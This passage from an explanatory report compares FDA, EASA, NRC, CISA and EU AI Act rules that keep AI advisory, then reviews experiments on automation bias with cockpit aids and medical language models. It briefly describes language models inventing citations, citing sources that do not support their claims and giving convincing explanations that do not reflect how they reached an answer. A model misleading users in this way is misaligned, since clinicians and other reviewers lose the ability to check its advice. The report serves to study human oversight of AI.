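| One drug, when several are appropriate | Regulated device | Specific output, not covered by enforcement discretion |
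| Ranked list for emergencies in which treatment must start at once | Regulated device | Too little time for independent review |
| Ranked list without the full study reports, best-matching studies or drug warnings | Regulated device | The doctor cannot review the basis |
| Ranked list based on the software's own reading of a biopsy slide | Regulated device | Analyses a medical image |
| Ranked list shown to the patient instead of a doctor | Regulated device | The user is not a health professional |

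The version with missing disclosures follows FDA's almost identical example of a recommender for depression treatments. The other changes apply the agency's reasoning to the cancer product.

The table does not show how accurate each version is. The version without study reports could give exactly the same advice as the exempt one. In another of FDA's examples, software suggests what to do after a mammogram, using the written findings and other parts of the patient's record. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and summarized its performance. It still does not qualify for the exemption, partly because the doctor cannot tell what information the software used or which variables most influenced its advice.

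This makes sense if the purpose is to decide who checks the software. The law lets clinicians' review replace FDA oversight when they can assess the advice for themselves, and FDA oversees the product when they can't. A mediocre but well-documented tool can therefore be exempt while a more accurate but opaque one is regulated, on the assumption that clinicians will notice the mediocre tool's mistakes.

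### Reviewable advice and reviewed advice

That assumption may be false even when software meets every criterion. The Act covers software "intended for the purpose of enabling" an independent review, but it does not require anyone to carry out the review or require developers to show that clinicians usually do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exempt recommender gives 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Doctors who open the supporting studies catch 60 per cent of the errors, and doctors who don't catch 10 per cent. If doctors always open the studies, 20 wrong recommendations get through. If they open them in only one case in ten, the overall catch rate falls to 15 per cent and 42 or 43 get through. The software and its labelling are the same in both scenarios, so its legal status is too, but patients in the second have much less protection.

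FDA's treatment of time has the same weakness. A decision that can wait a week is not time-critical, yet a doctor with a full waiting room may have only a few minutes for it. In its examples of software that passes, FDA simply states that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training". Whether that is true depends partly on hospital staffing, which the developer does not control.

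Still, a rule based on intended use has practical advantages. Developers need to know whether a product is a device before they sell it, when there may be no record of how clinicians use it. They also control what the screen shows but not whether a doctor reads it. If the rule depended on whether clinicians actually reviewed the recommendations, the same product could be a device in one hospital and not in another. FDA could narrow the gap between intended and actual review by asking for usability tests in which some recommendations are deliberately wrong. The guidance mentions usability testing but does not specify how many errors users should catch.

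Congress allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to remove a software function's exemption if the Secretary finds, after notice and a comment period, that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Act also requires a report every two years on the risks and benefits of exempt software. FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) drew on published research, expert interviews and adverse-event reports, and found more benefits than risks across the five exempt categories. This is weak evidence about whether clinicians review the software's advice, because when a doctor accepts a bad recommendation, the hospital may record only the doctor's mistake and the software may go unreported.

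### Developers' objections

Many developers thought the 2022 guidance went beyond the statute, which mentions neither urgency nor a minimum number of options. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, whose members include software developers, petitioned FDA to rescind the guidance. According to MedTech Dive, the coalition wanted exempt software to be allowed to recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and did not want urgency to lead automatically to regulation. It also warned that the guidance could discourage innovators. BioWorld reported that the law professor Barbara Evans argued in a second petition that the guidance disregarded the First Amendment, which protects free speech. But Bayesian Health, which makes software to detect sepsis, and the Mayo Clinic, which was developing algorithms to detect heart conditions, told MedTech Dive that the clarity was helpful.

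In its 2026 guidance, FDA gave the coalition much of what it wanted on single recommendations but almost nothing on urgency. The agency still does not define "time-critical", a problem the National Law Review raised in 2022 and Covington found unresolved in 2026, so developers have to infer the boundary from examples. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours is time-critical, while software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant is not. Software that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure is also time-critical, though FDA does not say how far ahead that software predicts. Yet software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests intravenous fluids can be exempt. A company whose product predicts kidney failure within three days would struggle to tell which side of the boundary it falls on.

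The complaint about vagueness is fair, but the case for exempting urgent software is weaker. Clinicians are least able to check software when they must act at once, so urgent software most needs someone else to have checked it beforehand. Regulation may delay software whose fast warnings can save lives, but it does not ban it.

Developers also objected to how much they would have to disclose. AdvaMed, a trade association for medical technology companies, said in comments on an earlier draft that transparency should focus on "the information underlying the recommendation" and not the algorithm. RAPS's *Industry Raises Concerns With FDA Draft Guidance* reports that Health IT Now, a coalition that promotes health software, agreed. The statutory phrase "the basis for such recommendations" could mean either the medical evidence for a recommendation or the process by which the software reached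 it.

FDA has moved partway toward the developers' position. Its 2022 guidance recommended a summary of the software's "logic or methods". The 2026 version recommends a summary of the "general approach", which could include logic and methods, at a level of detail suited to the user. But FDA still says that it helps clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, and it expects adequate background information even when software is complex or proprietary. A doctor who sees only the evidence may miss how the software went wrong, because a study's finding can be sound but not apply to that patient.

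### Opaque models and general-purpose chatbots

Safety critics argue that large language models cannot meet the independent-review criterion. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, an article on legal liability for AI misdiagnosis, points out that a model produces its answer from probabilities over successive pieces of text, which a clinician cannot usefully inspect. If the clinician asks for an explanation, the model generates more text, which may sound convincing without describing how it reached the answer. The model may also invent a source or cite a real one that does not support its claim, and the clinician would have to check every source to detect the second problem.

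This objection is strongest if "basis" means the model's computation. A doctor can often check a drug recommendation against a treatment guideline without knowing how the software produced it, just as they can check a colleague's suggestion. If "basis" means the medical evidence, a language model that supplied accurate, relevant sources might meet the criterion. Whether explanations help people catch errors is a separate empirical question. FDA has not settled how the criterion applies to these models. Its guidance lists AI among the techniques a developer might summarise, but Covington notes that the guidance does not explain how AI-enabled products could meet the criteria or how FDA will regulate medical chatbots for clinicians.

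General-purpose chatbots also expose a weakness in relying on intended use. Weissman and colleagues (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like decision support*, found that across a range of scenarios, two popular models readily gave the kind of advice that FDA regulates, although FDA had authorised neither as a decision-support device. A developer can say that its general-purpose model is not for clinical use, but a doctor or patient can still ask it what to do in an emergency. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that the models carry disclaimers against use for clinical decisions, but that the public increasingly uses them for health decisions.

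Medical disclaimers have also become less common in the models' answers, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025), which tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on medical questions, mammograms, chest X-rays and skin images. A disclaimer does not make the advice easier to review, but it gives users more reason to try to review it.

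The developer's stated purpose is harder to rely on when a company sells a chatbot specifically for health. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them for care, and that FDA should therefore regulate it as a device. If they are right about its intended use, the decision-support exemption would not apply, because it covers only advice to health professionals and ChatGPT Health advises patients.

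## Advisory rules in aviation and critical infrastructure, and how the four domains compare

The FDA decides how to treat medical software largely by whether a clinician could check its advice, while European aviation regulators mainly consider how much of the decision the software takes over.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets and enforces safety rules for aviation in the EU. Its guidance on AI is still provisional. Issue 02 of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers assistance to people and human-AI teaming. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on a proposed Issue 03, which adds advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

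### EASA's levels

The table summarises the levels in Issue 02, where EASA builds on the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues. "Authority" means the ability to decide without the other party's approval.

| Level | What the AI does | User's authority | Example | Human-factors evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | Display that picks out nearby aircraft | Existing rules for interface design |
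| 1B, assistance | Helps the user choose an action | Full | Suggested diversion route | Explanations that help the user judge the advice |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts on set tasks while the user can check and override everything | Full | Automatic set-up for landing | Also timely feedback and a chance to veto |
| 2B, collaboration | Makes some decisions itself and reallocates tasks with the user | Partial | Virtual co-pilot | Also a shared picture of the situation |
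| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, with human override after an alert | Limited | One person supervising several drones | Enough information to override, with further guidance to come |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts alone | None | Fully autonomous flight | None in operation, since there is no user |

In a paper for a September conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, in which AI processes information but does not interact directly with a user and has no link to a decision.

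Developers must classify a system by the most it can do, even if an airline will use less, and must choose the higher level when in doubt. The level stays the same when a pilot switches to a less automated mode. These rules prevent a manufacturer from getting a system classified as advisory while leaving more automated features in it for later use. Pilots can still gradually come to accept advice without checking it.

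An advisory-only rule corresponds roughly to Level 1, but the boundary with Level 2 is unclear. EASA writes that the user carries out all actions at Level 1, yet a later note allows automatic action there in some cases. The description of Level 2A also covers systems that carry out a decision the user has made. If software suggests a radio frequency and tunes the radio when the pilot taps "accept", the suggestion belongs at 1B, but the tuning could put the system at 2A. Sheridan and Verplank's level 5 has the same ambiguity about whether approving counts as acting.

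At Level 2A, an automatic landing can proceed unless the pilot intervenes, which puts the pilot on the loop. EASA still describes the pilot's authority as "full" because the pilot can override the system at any time.

### What a pilot needs in order to refuse

For Level 1A, EASA sees no need for new human-factors guidance because it expects little change in how people work. The Tornado case is a reason for doubt, since the fatal error there was a wrong label on a display. Existing rules for large aeroplanes offer some protection, because they require a flight deck that reduces crew errors and helps crews manage those that still occur.

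From Level 1B upwards, users need explanations. EASA considers an explanation relevant if the user can use it to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. It might include the system's goal, the factors it weighed and the source of its data. If software recommends a diversion because of bad weather, a pilot who sees that it used an old weather report has reason to question the recommendation. EASA also wants training to cover what to do when the system is uncertain or operating outside the conditions it was designed for.

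Two parts of this guidance could weaken a pilot's review. First, designers may match the detail of an explanation to the user's trust in the system, because users who trust it may accept less detail. But those users are probably also the most likely to accept a wrong recommendation. Second, EASA sees no benefit in explaining a decision in real time in urgent situations, so the explanation may come afterwards. That may be sensible for a busy pilot, but it comes too late to help the pilot reject the recommendation. FDA, by contrast, treats urgency as a reason to regulate the software.

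For human-AI teaming, EASA adapts the cockpit practice of having a second person check important actions. If procedures require validation, the system should ask the user for a cross-check and leave time to intervene. In complex situations, the system should also be able to check the user by spotting a poor strategy and arguing for a better one, but it must be able to act on the user's rejection of its proposal.

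EASA has other safeguards besides the user. It assigns software an assurance level based on how serious a failure could be, and will initially refuse machine-learning components at the most critical levels. It also wants recordings that let investigators reconstruct what the system showed and what the user did before an accident. Airlines could use similar records to study how often crews reject advice that proves wrong.

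The conference paper applies a similar principle to AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. EASA writes that a tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without doing so, they should qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. Unlike the US medical exemption, this principle depends on whether people actually verify the output. EASA adds that having a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

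### From guidance to rules

In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), which it presents as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover Levels 1 and 2, including human factors, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to build them into the rules for each area of aviation. The AI levels aren't yet binding by themselves, but an airliner can't enter service without certification, so its manufacturer must satisfy the regulator about any AI that affects safety.

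A rule about human oversight will be harder to apply to advanced automation. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the proposed Issue 03, describes two arrangements for Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert, so nobody may learn of a fault that triggers no alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate "operational oversight system" imitates a watchful person. According to the essay, EASA intends both arrangements to meet the AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight, although software would do the overseeing in the second.

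The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been less specific about the human role. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles instead of levels of authority. The FAA wants to introduce AI gradually and to distinguish systems that finish learning before approval from those that keep learning in service. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with people.

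### Power reactors and physical plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, outlined its own levels of AI autonomy in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027. Level 0 has no AI. At Level 1, AI provides insights for work that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control. At Level 2, AI makes recommendations that could affect them, but a person vets and carries out those recommendations. At Level 3, AI makes decisions and operates equipment under human supervision. At Level 4, AI does both without relying on people.

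An advisory-only rule would stop at Level 2. The NRC's scale distinguishes harmless advice from dangerous advice, whereas EASA considers the severity of a failure separately. The word "vets" implies more than one click, but the plan doesn't specify how a plant would show that vetting happened. The NRC wrote the plan to prepare its own staff for AI, and the plan imposes no duties on plant owners.

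Older reactor rules are binding. Under federal regulation 10 CFR 50.54, anyone operating a reactor's controls must generally hold an operator's licence. Operating other equipment that could affect the reactor's power requires the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. These rules keep a qualified person involved even if AI recommended the change. Their wording may change, because the president ordered the NRC in May 2025 to overhaul its regulations within 18 months.

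Reactors also have safety functions that no regulator would want to make advisory. Conventional protection systems shut a reactor down automatically when measurements pass set limits. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency cooling started automatically, but operators who misread the state of the plant cut it back, contributing to a partial meltdown. Requiring human approval for every safety action would create more opportunities for such mistakes.

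Similar choices arise in other operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises against letting AI such as large language models make safety decisions for this equipment. The agencies want people to remain responsible for those decisions and able to run the equipment if the AI fails.

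In their voluntary guidance, the agencies also recommend ways to send data out to an AI system without giving it a standing connection back into the plant. This enforces the advisory role by technical means. For example, a model that recommends a chlorine dose for drinking water couldn't change the dose itself without a connection to the pumps. An operator could still enter a dangerous dose on its advice, so the plant would also need an independent limit on the pumps.

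### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems, including some used in infrastructure, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

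The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when a system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. Article 14 therefore doesn't treat an advisory system as safe just because a person has the last word. But overseers can be aware of the bias and still not resist it, and the article sets no rate at which they must catch the system's errors, which would show whether they do resist it.

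These duties don't apply yet. The high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the Act. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The December 2027 date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, including safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The August 2028 date applies to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

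Article 26 requires a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and notify the provider and authorities. For a large company, the maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

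A water company could meet the staffing duty on paper by naming a trained engineer, even if the engineer had to review 200 recommendations in an hour. The company would probably struggle to call that effective oversight, but Article 14 doesn't specify how much time a review needs. It also doesn't specify whether "effective" means taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, or achieving the synergy between person and AI that Gaube and colleagues describe, which is a harder standard. It gives deployers no way to measure any of these. Technical standards may fill some of the gap.

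The Act sets a more exact rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately verify a match before a deployer acts on it, whereas one reviewer is enough for most other high-risk advice. Legislation may waive the two-person requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate.

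Article 14 doesn't cover all advisory systems. A system for one of the Act's listed uses may not count as high-risk if it only does preparatory work and doesn't materially influence the decision. Software that sorts fault reports might be exempt for this reason. But if engineers stop reading the reports it ranks lowest, the software gains a great deal of influence even though its function hasn't changed.

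Article 14 doesn't apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account in aviation rules. EASA's 2025 proposal is meant to do this. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it doesn't cover nuclear command.

### Comparing the four domains

| | Nuclear command | US medicine | European aviation | Critical infrastructure |
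|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule bind? | Mostly political promises | The statute does, FDA's guidance does not | Certification does, the AI levels do not yet | US reactor rules do, NRC's AI levels and CISA's guidance do not, Article 14 will from December 2027 |
| What is reserved for people? | The decision to use nuclear weapons and, in some texts, actions that inform or execute it | The clinician's judgement, if the software is to be exempt | All decisions at Level 1, fewer at higher levels | Reactor controls in US law, and safety decisions in CISA's advice on language models |
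| What must the reviewer do? | Rarely specified | Be able to review the basis of the advice, though nobody must show that the review happened | Understand the advice, cross-check and intervene | Hold a licence at US reactors, and be competent and aware of automation bias under Article 14 |
| Must anyone measure the catch rate? | No | No | No set measure, though crews take part in flight-deck evaluations | No set measure, though reactor operators take simulator tests |
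| What follows a breach? | No agreed verification or penalty | FDA can regulate the software as a device and act against unauthorised sale | EASA can refuse or withdraw approval | NRC can fine or shut down a plant, and AI Act fines will apply |

These rules differ in how much protection would remain if reviewers approved everything and caught no errors. A promise that a human decides would then prevent no errors. The medical exemption would let every wrong recommendation through, however well the developer had documented it. EASA's refusal to allow machine learning in the most critical components would still limit the damage, as would a plant network that the AI cannot access.

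Limits on the system are therefore the safer choice when nobody knows how well people catch errors. However, they exclude some AI that would have helped, and they can't stop a person from acting on bad advice.

Aviation and nuclear power are best placed to test people together with the AI system, because both already use realistic simulators. Reactor operators, for instance, face failed instruments in their licensing exams, and examiners could add wrong AI recommendations to the same sessions.

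## How people come to accept advice without checking it

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have given people wrong automated advice and counted how many followed it. The early experiments used mock cockpits, and recent ones have tested doctors using language models. In most of these experiments, people followed a large share of the wrong advice, sometimes even when better evidence was on the same screen. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that this tendency erodes a user's ability to control an AI system. An advisory-only rule depends on that ability.

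The process usually starts with good advice. A new user checks most recommendations, finds few mistakes and begins to check less. The user then finds even fewer mistakes, partly because they are checking fewer recommendations, and so sees no reason to trust the advice less.

Suppose a pharmacist receives 1,000 recommendations a month, of which 10 are wrong, and checking a wrong recommendation reveals the mistake half the time. A pharmacist who checks everything finds five mistakes a month. One who checks a tenth of the recommendations finds one mistake every two months. The same software looks ten times as reliable to the second pharmacist, which seems like a good reason to check even less.

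The cycle is weaker where people discover mistakes in some other way. Anyone can see the next day that a weather forecast was wrong. A missed diagnosis may surface years later at a different hospital, and the doctor who accepted the software's answer may never hear about it.

People may stop checking because their attention is on other work, because they think the system is more competent than it is, or because checking takes effort and rarely seems useful. These causes often occur together, but a remedy for one may not address the others. Telling reviewers that a system makes mistakes might correct an inflated opinion of it, but it won't help someone who is too busy to look.

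### When checking less is reasonable

Checking everything a reliable system recommends would waste a lot of time, so a drop in checking isn't by itself a bias. As before, let *e* be the probability that the advice is wrong. Let *d* be the chance that a check exposes a mistake, *H* the harm avoided by catching one, and *k* the cost of the check. A check is worth making when

*e* × *d* × *H* > *k*

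Suppose a mistake takes ten hours to fix, and a two-minute check catches half of all mistakes. If the system is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a check saves 0.01 × 0.5 × 600 = 3 minutes on average, which is more time than it takes. If the system improves and is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, a check saves only 18 seconds on average, so a reviewer who stops checking is behaving sensibly.

Checking less becomes a bias when the reviewer misjudges one of these quantities. The pharmacist who rarely checks will underestimate *e*. A short run of success is also weak evidence of reliability, because a system that errs on average once in 100 recommendations has a 37 per cent chance of making no mistakes in its first 100.

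Reviewers can also misjudge *H*, which varies enormously between cases. If accepting a false missile warning could start a war, almost any check is worth making. But people form their habits on ordinary cases, where skipping the check did no harm. The reviewer who saves effort is also often not the person harmed by the mistake, so skipping a check can make sense for a busy doctor and still be bad for the patient.

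Bias is easiest to recognise when checking takes almost no effort and the person still follows the advice against better evidence. Researchers deliberately created this situation in the early cockpit experiments.

### Experiments in mock cockpits

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they described as the first empirical evidence of how automation-induced "complacency" affects performance. Their volunteers did other flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines, and had to notice any fault the system missed. The share of faults it missed stayed constant for some volunteers and rose and fell during the session for others.

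After about 20 minutes of monitoring alongside other tasks, volunteers whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose system's reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, volunteers detected failures very efficiently whether the reliability was constant or variable. Engineers normally try to make a system's performance as steady as possible, but this can make its failures harder to notice for people who have other work to do.

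*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people working with and without an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights, in which they kept a moving target centred with a joystick, reported when they passed points on a map and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

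Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the gauges and map were always accurate, so a student who saw a conflict knew which source to believe.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
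| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Does not apply |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The first row shows omission errors and the second shows commission errors. The students rejected only about a third of the wrong instructions. One student rejected all six, while 23 per cent followed all six.

The students seem to have used the aid's messages in place of looking at the gauges. They underrated the aid, estimating that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct when 94 per cent were, so an inflated opinion of it can't explain their reliance. They also knew that the gauges were always right, yet they mostly followed the aid's instructions. Students with the aid found the task as difficult as those without it, reported as much effort and did no better at the joystick task, which needed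 the most constant attention.

Over all 100 events, the students with the aid scored higher than those without it. The published paper's abstract states that the students without an aid did better, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. On these figures, the aid would have lowered the average score only if it had failed on more than about a fifth of events, assuming the students behaved the same way. An employer interested in average performance should therefore keep such an aid. But the employer could not have relied on these students to stop the aid's mistakes, because they missed about two in three.

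Professional pilots made mistakes similar to the students'. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. In flight, the alerting system falsely signaled a fire, and nearly all the pilots shut down an engine.

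The pilots had some reason to shut down the engine. An engine fire is dangerous, and an airliner can fly with one engine off, so acting on a false alarm may be a smaller mistake than ignoring a real one. That would justify a shutdown if the evidence were unclear, but it doesn't justify skipping a quick look at the other indicators.

Mosier and colleagues found that when the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An investigator who asks a reviewer whether they checked the advice may therefore get an honest but wrong answer.

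In the same study, pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors, which is some evidence that effort and motivation matter. However, the experimenters' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. Perhaps careful pilots both check more and feel more responsible, in which case holding a careless pilot responsible might change little.

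Later reviews kept the basic finding but put more weight on attention. In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a paper on language models, they held that complacency and automation bias both come from how people divide limited attention, and that people skip checks most when their mental workload is high. In a 2012 systematic review centred on clinical decision support, Goddard and colleagues documented how often automation bias occurs and what increases or reduces it. They concluded that relying too much on automated advice can lead people to adopt wrong judgements.

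### Wrong advice from language models

Unlike the cockpit aids, which gave short, standard messages, a language model gives reasons in fluent, confident prose, often with citations. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users can mistake this style for a sign of reliability, since a model may state an invented fact in the same way as a true one. Excessive trust, which Skitka's students did not have, may therefore matter more with language models.

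*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 enrolled. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources.

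Half the doctors saw the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, calls these errors "hallucinations", the usual term for false content that a model presents as fact. Assessors scored the range of diagnoses each doctor considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group the doctor was in.

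Doctors given unmodified advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the doctors' top diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the loss on the affected cases was about twice as large, or 28 points on the overall score and 37 on the top diagnosis.

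Even so, the trial doesn't show that flawed advice left the doctors worse off than no advice, because every doctor had access to the model. Part of the difference may come from good advice helping the first group. That is plausible because *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that doctors in a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations did reduce clinicians' accuracy.

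Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published in August, asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. The doctors recorded their own answers before seeing any advice. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. The study used the model's own mistakes instead of planted ones.

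The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent after they saw the model's advice. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. When a doctor was right at first and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 65 per cent of the time. Chanda and colleagues point out that this is far from blind acceptance, but doctors still abandoned a correct answer after wrong advice in about a third of such cases.

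Doctors who thought none of the cited sources supported the model's wrong answer kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. Looking at the evidence misled these doctors, so a lack of checking doesn't explain their mistakes.

The numbers are small, and the doctors were not randomly assigned to believe a citation. Doctors already persuaded by the model's answer may have read the source more generously, so their rating may partly be a result of that persuasion. Either way, the result is a problem for a rule like the FDA's independent-review criterion, which relies on clinicians examining the basis of a recommendation, because they may examine it and wrongly conclude that it is sound.

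### Whether knowledge of AI protects people

The doctors in Pakistan still made errors after 20 hours of training. The training may have reduced those errors, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

A much larger experiment compared people with different knowledge of AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. According to their 2023 preprint, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft from a partly or fully obscured picture. Some then received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer, while others received no suggestion. The researchers chose at random whether the suggestion was right.

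Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. They thought people who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, those who knew a little would overestimate it, and those who knew a lot would understand its limits. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index of AI background. The estimated chance that people switched their answer after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent at the top.

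These rates understate how often people gave way when they disagreed with a suggestion, because they include rounds in which the suggestion matched the participant's first answer. If right and wrong suggestions were equally common, as the design implies, about half of them would have contradicted that answer. A switching rate of 25 per cent then means that people gave way in roughly half of all disagreements to an adviser that was no better than chance, which they had no way of knowing.

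The fall at the top is the least certain part of the curve. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a 0-to-1 index, and only 25 people got both knowledge questions completely right. The preprint's coefficients seem to place the 16 per cent figure at an index of about 1, but the highest score in the sample was 0.86, where the same formula gives about 19 per cent. For most participants, the fitted curve was still rising, so somewhat more familiarity with AI went with more reliance on it.

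If experts switched less often, that wouldn't prove they had better judgement, since they may have rejected more of the right suggestions as well as more of the wrong ones.

People switched more often for a human analyst than for an AI when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained, but more often for the AI when they described the adviser as still in training. Participants may have assumed that even unfinished software would beat a novice.

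Horowitz (2026), writing about nuclear stability, suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. The experiment gives some reason to expect this of people who become real experts, but less reason to expect it of officers whose short course makes them comfortable with a system without teaching them where it fails. Because the experiment compared different people at one moment, it can't show how a person changes after years of using a system that is nearly always right.

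### How well the experiments predict real use

One objection is that the participants had little at stake. Skitka's students took part for course credit, and a pilot who shut down a simulated engine would have put no one in danger. People might check more carefully when a mistake could kill someone or end their career.

High stakes don't always have that effect, though. Ibrahim and colleagues cite US lawyers who unknowingly submitted a brief with six cases that a language model had made up. The lawyers had professional duties and reputations to protect, and could have found the error by looking up the cases. The researchers also used three language models to sort 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found that incidents involving overreliance had increased as AI spread. Such reports can't show how common overreliance is, because people seldom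 file one when a reviewer catches the mistake.

Experiments have found similar behaviour in pilots and doctors, which weakens the objection that studies used student volunteers. Of the 46 doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study, 20 had at least ten years' experience after residency. But experiments remove advantages that professionals have at work, where they can ask a colleague, order another test or learn over several years which of a system's recommendations to distrust.

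A more serious problem is that the high error rates in the experiments probably make people look more careful than they would be in practice. Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100. In the Pakistani trial, half the recommendations in one group were wrong. Even the natural mistakes in Chanda and colleagues' study affected about one answer in eight. A system in service may fail once in thousands of recommendations, so its users get far fewer reminders that it can fail. Parasuraman and colleagues' finding on constant reliability suggests that people notice less when nothing prompts them to keep watching.

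Researchers use high error rates because realistic ones require so many cases to test. Planting 30 wrong recommendations at a rate of one in 1,000 requires reviewers to work through 30,000 cases. An organisation that plants them more densely will finish sooner, but its reviewers will have recently seen the system fail, and it should expect reviewers who haven't to catch a smaller share of the errors.

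## What mammography software shows about reliance on advice

Breast screening offers evidence on how people use automated advice in their ordinary work. Radiologists make huge numbers of similar decisions, and cancer registries later show which ones were wrong. US radiologists have had advisory software since 1998.

Three measures describe how well a radiologist reads mammograms (breast X-rays). Suppose 1,000 women get a mammogram and 5 of them have cancer. The radiologist calls back 4 of those 5 for more tests, along with 90 of the 995 women without cancer.

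- Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the radiologist recalls: 4 ÷ 5 = 80 per cent.
- Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist does not recall: 905 ÷ 995 = 91 per cent.
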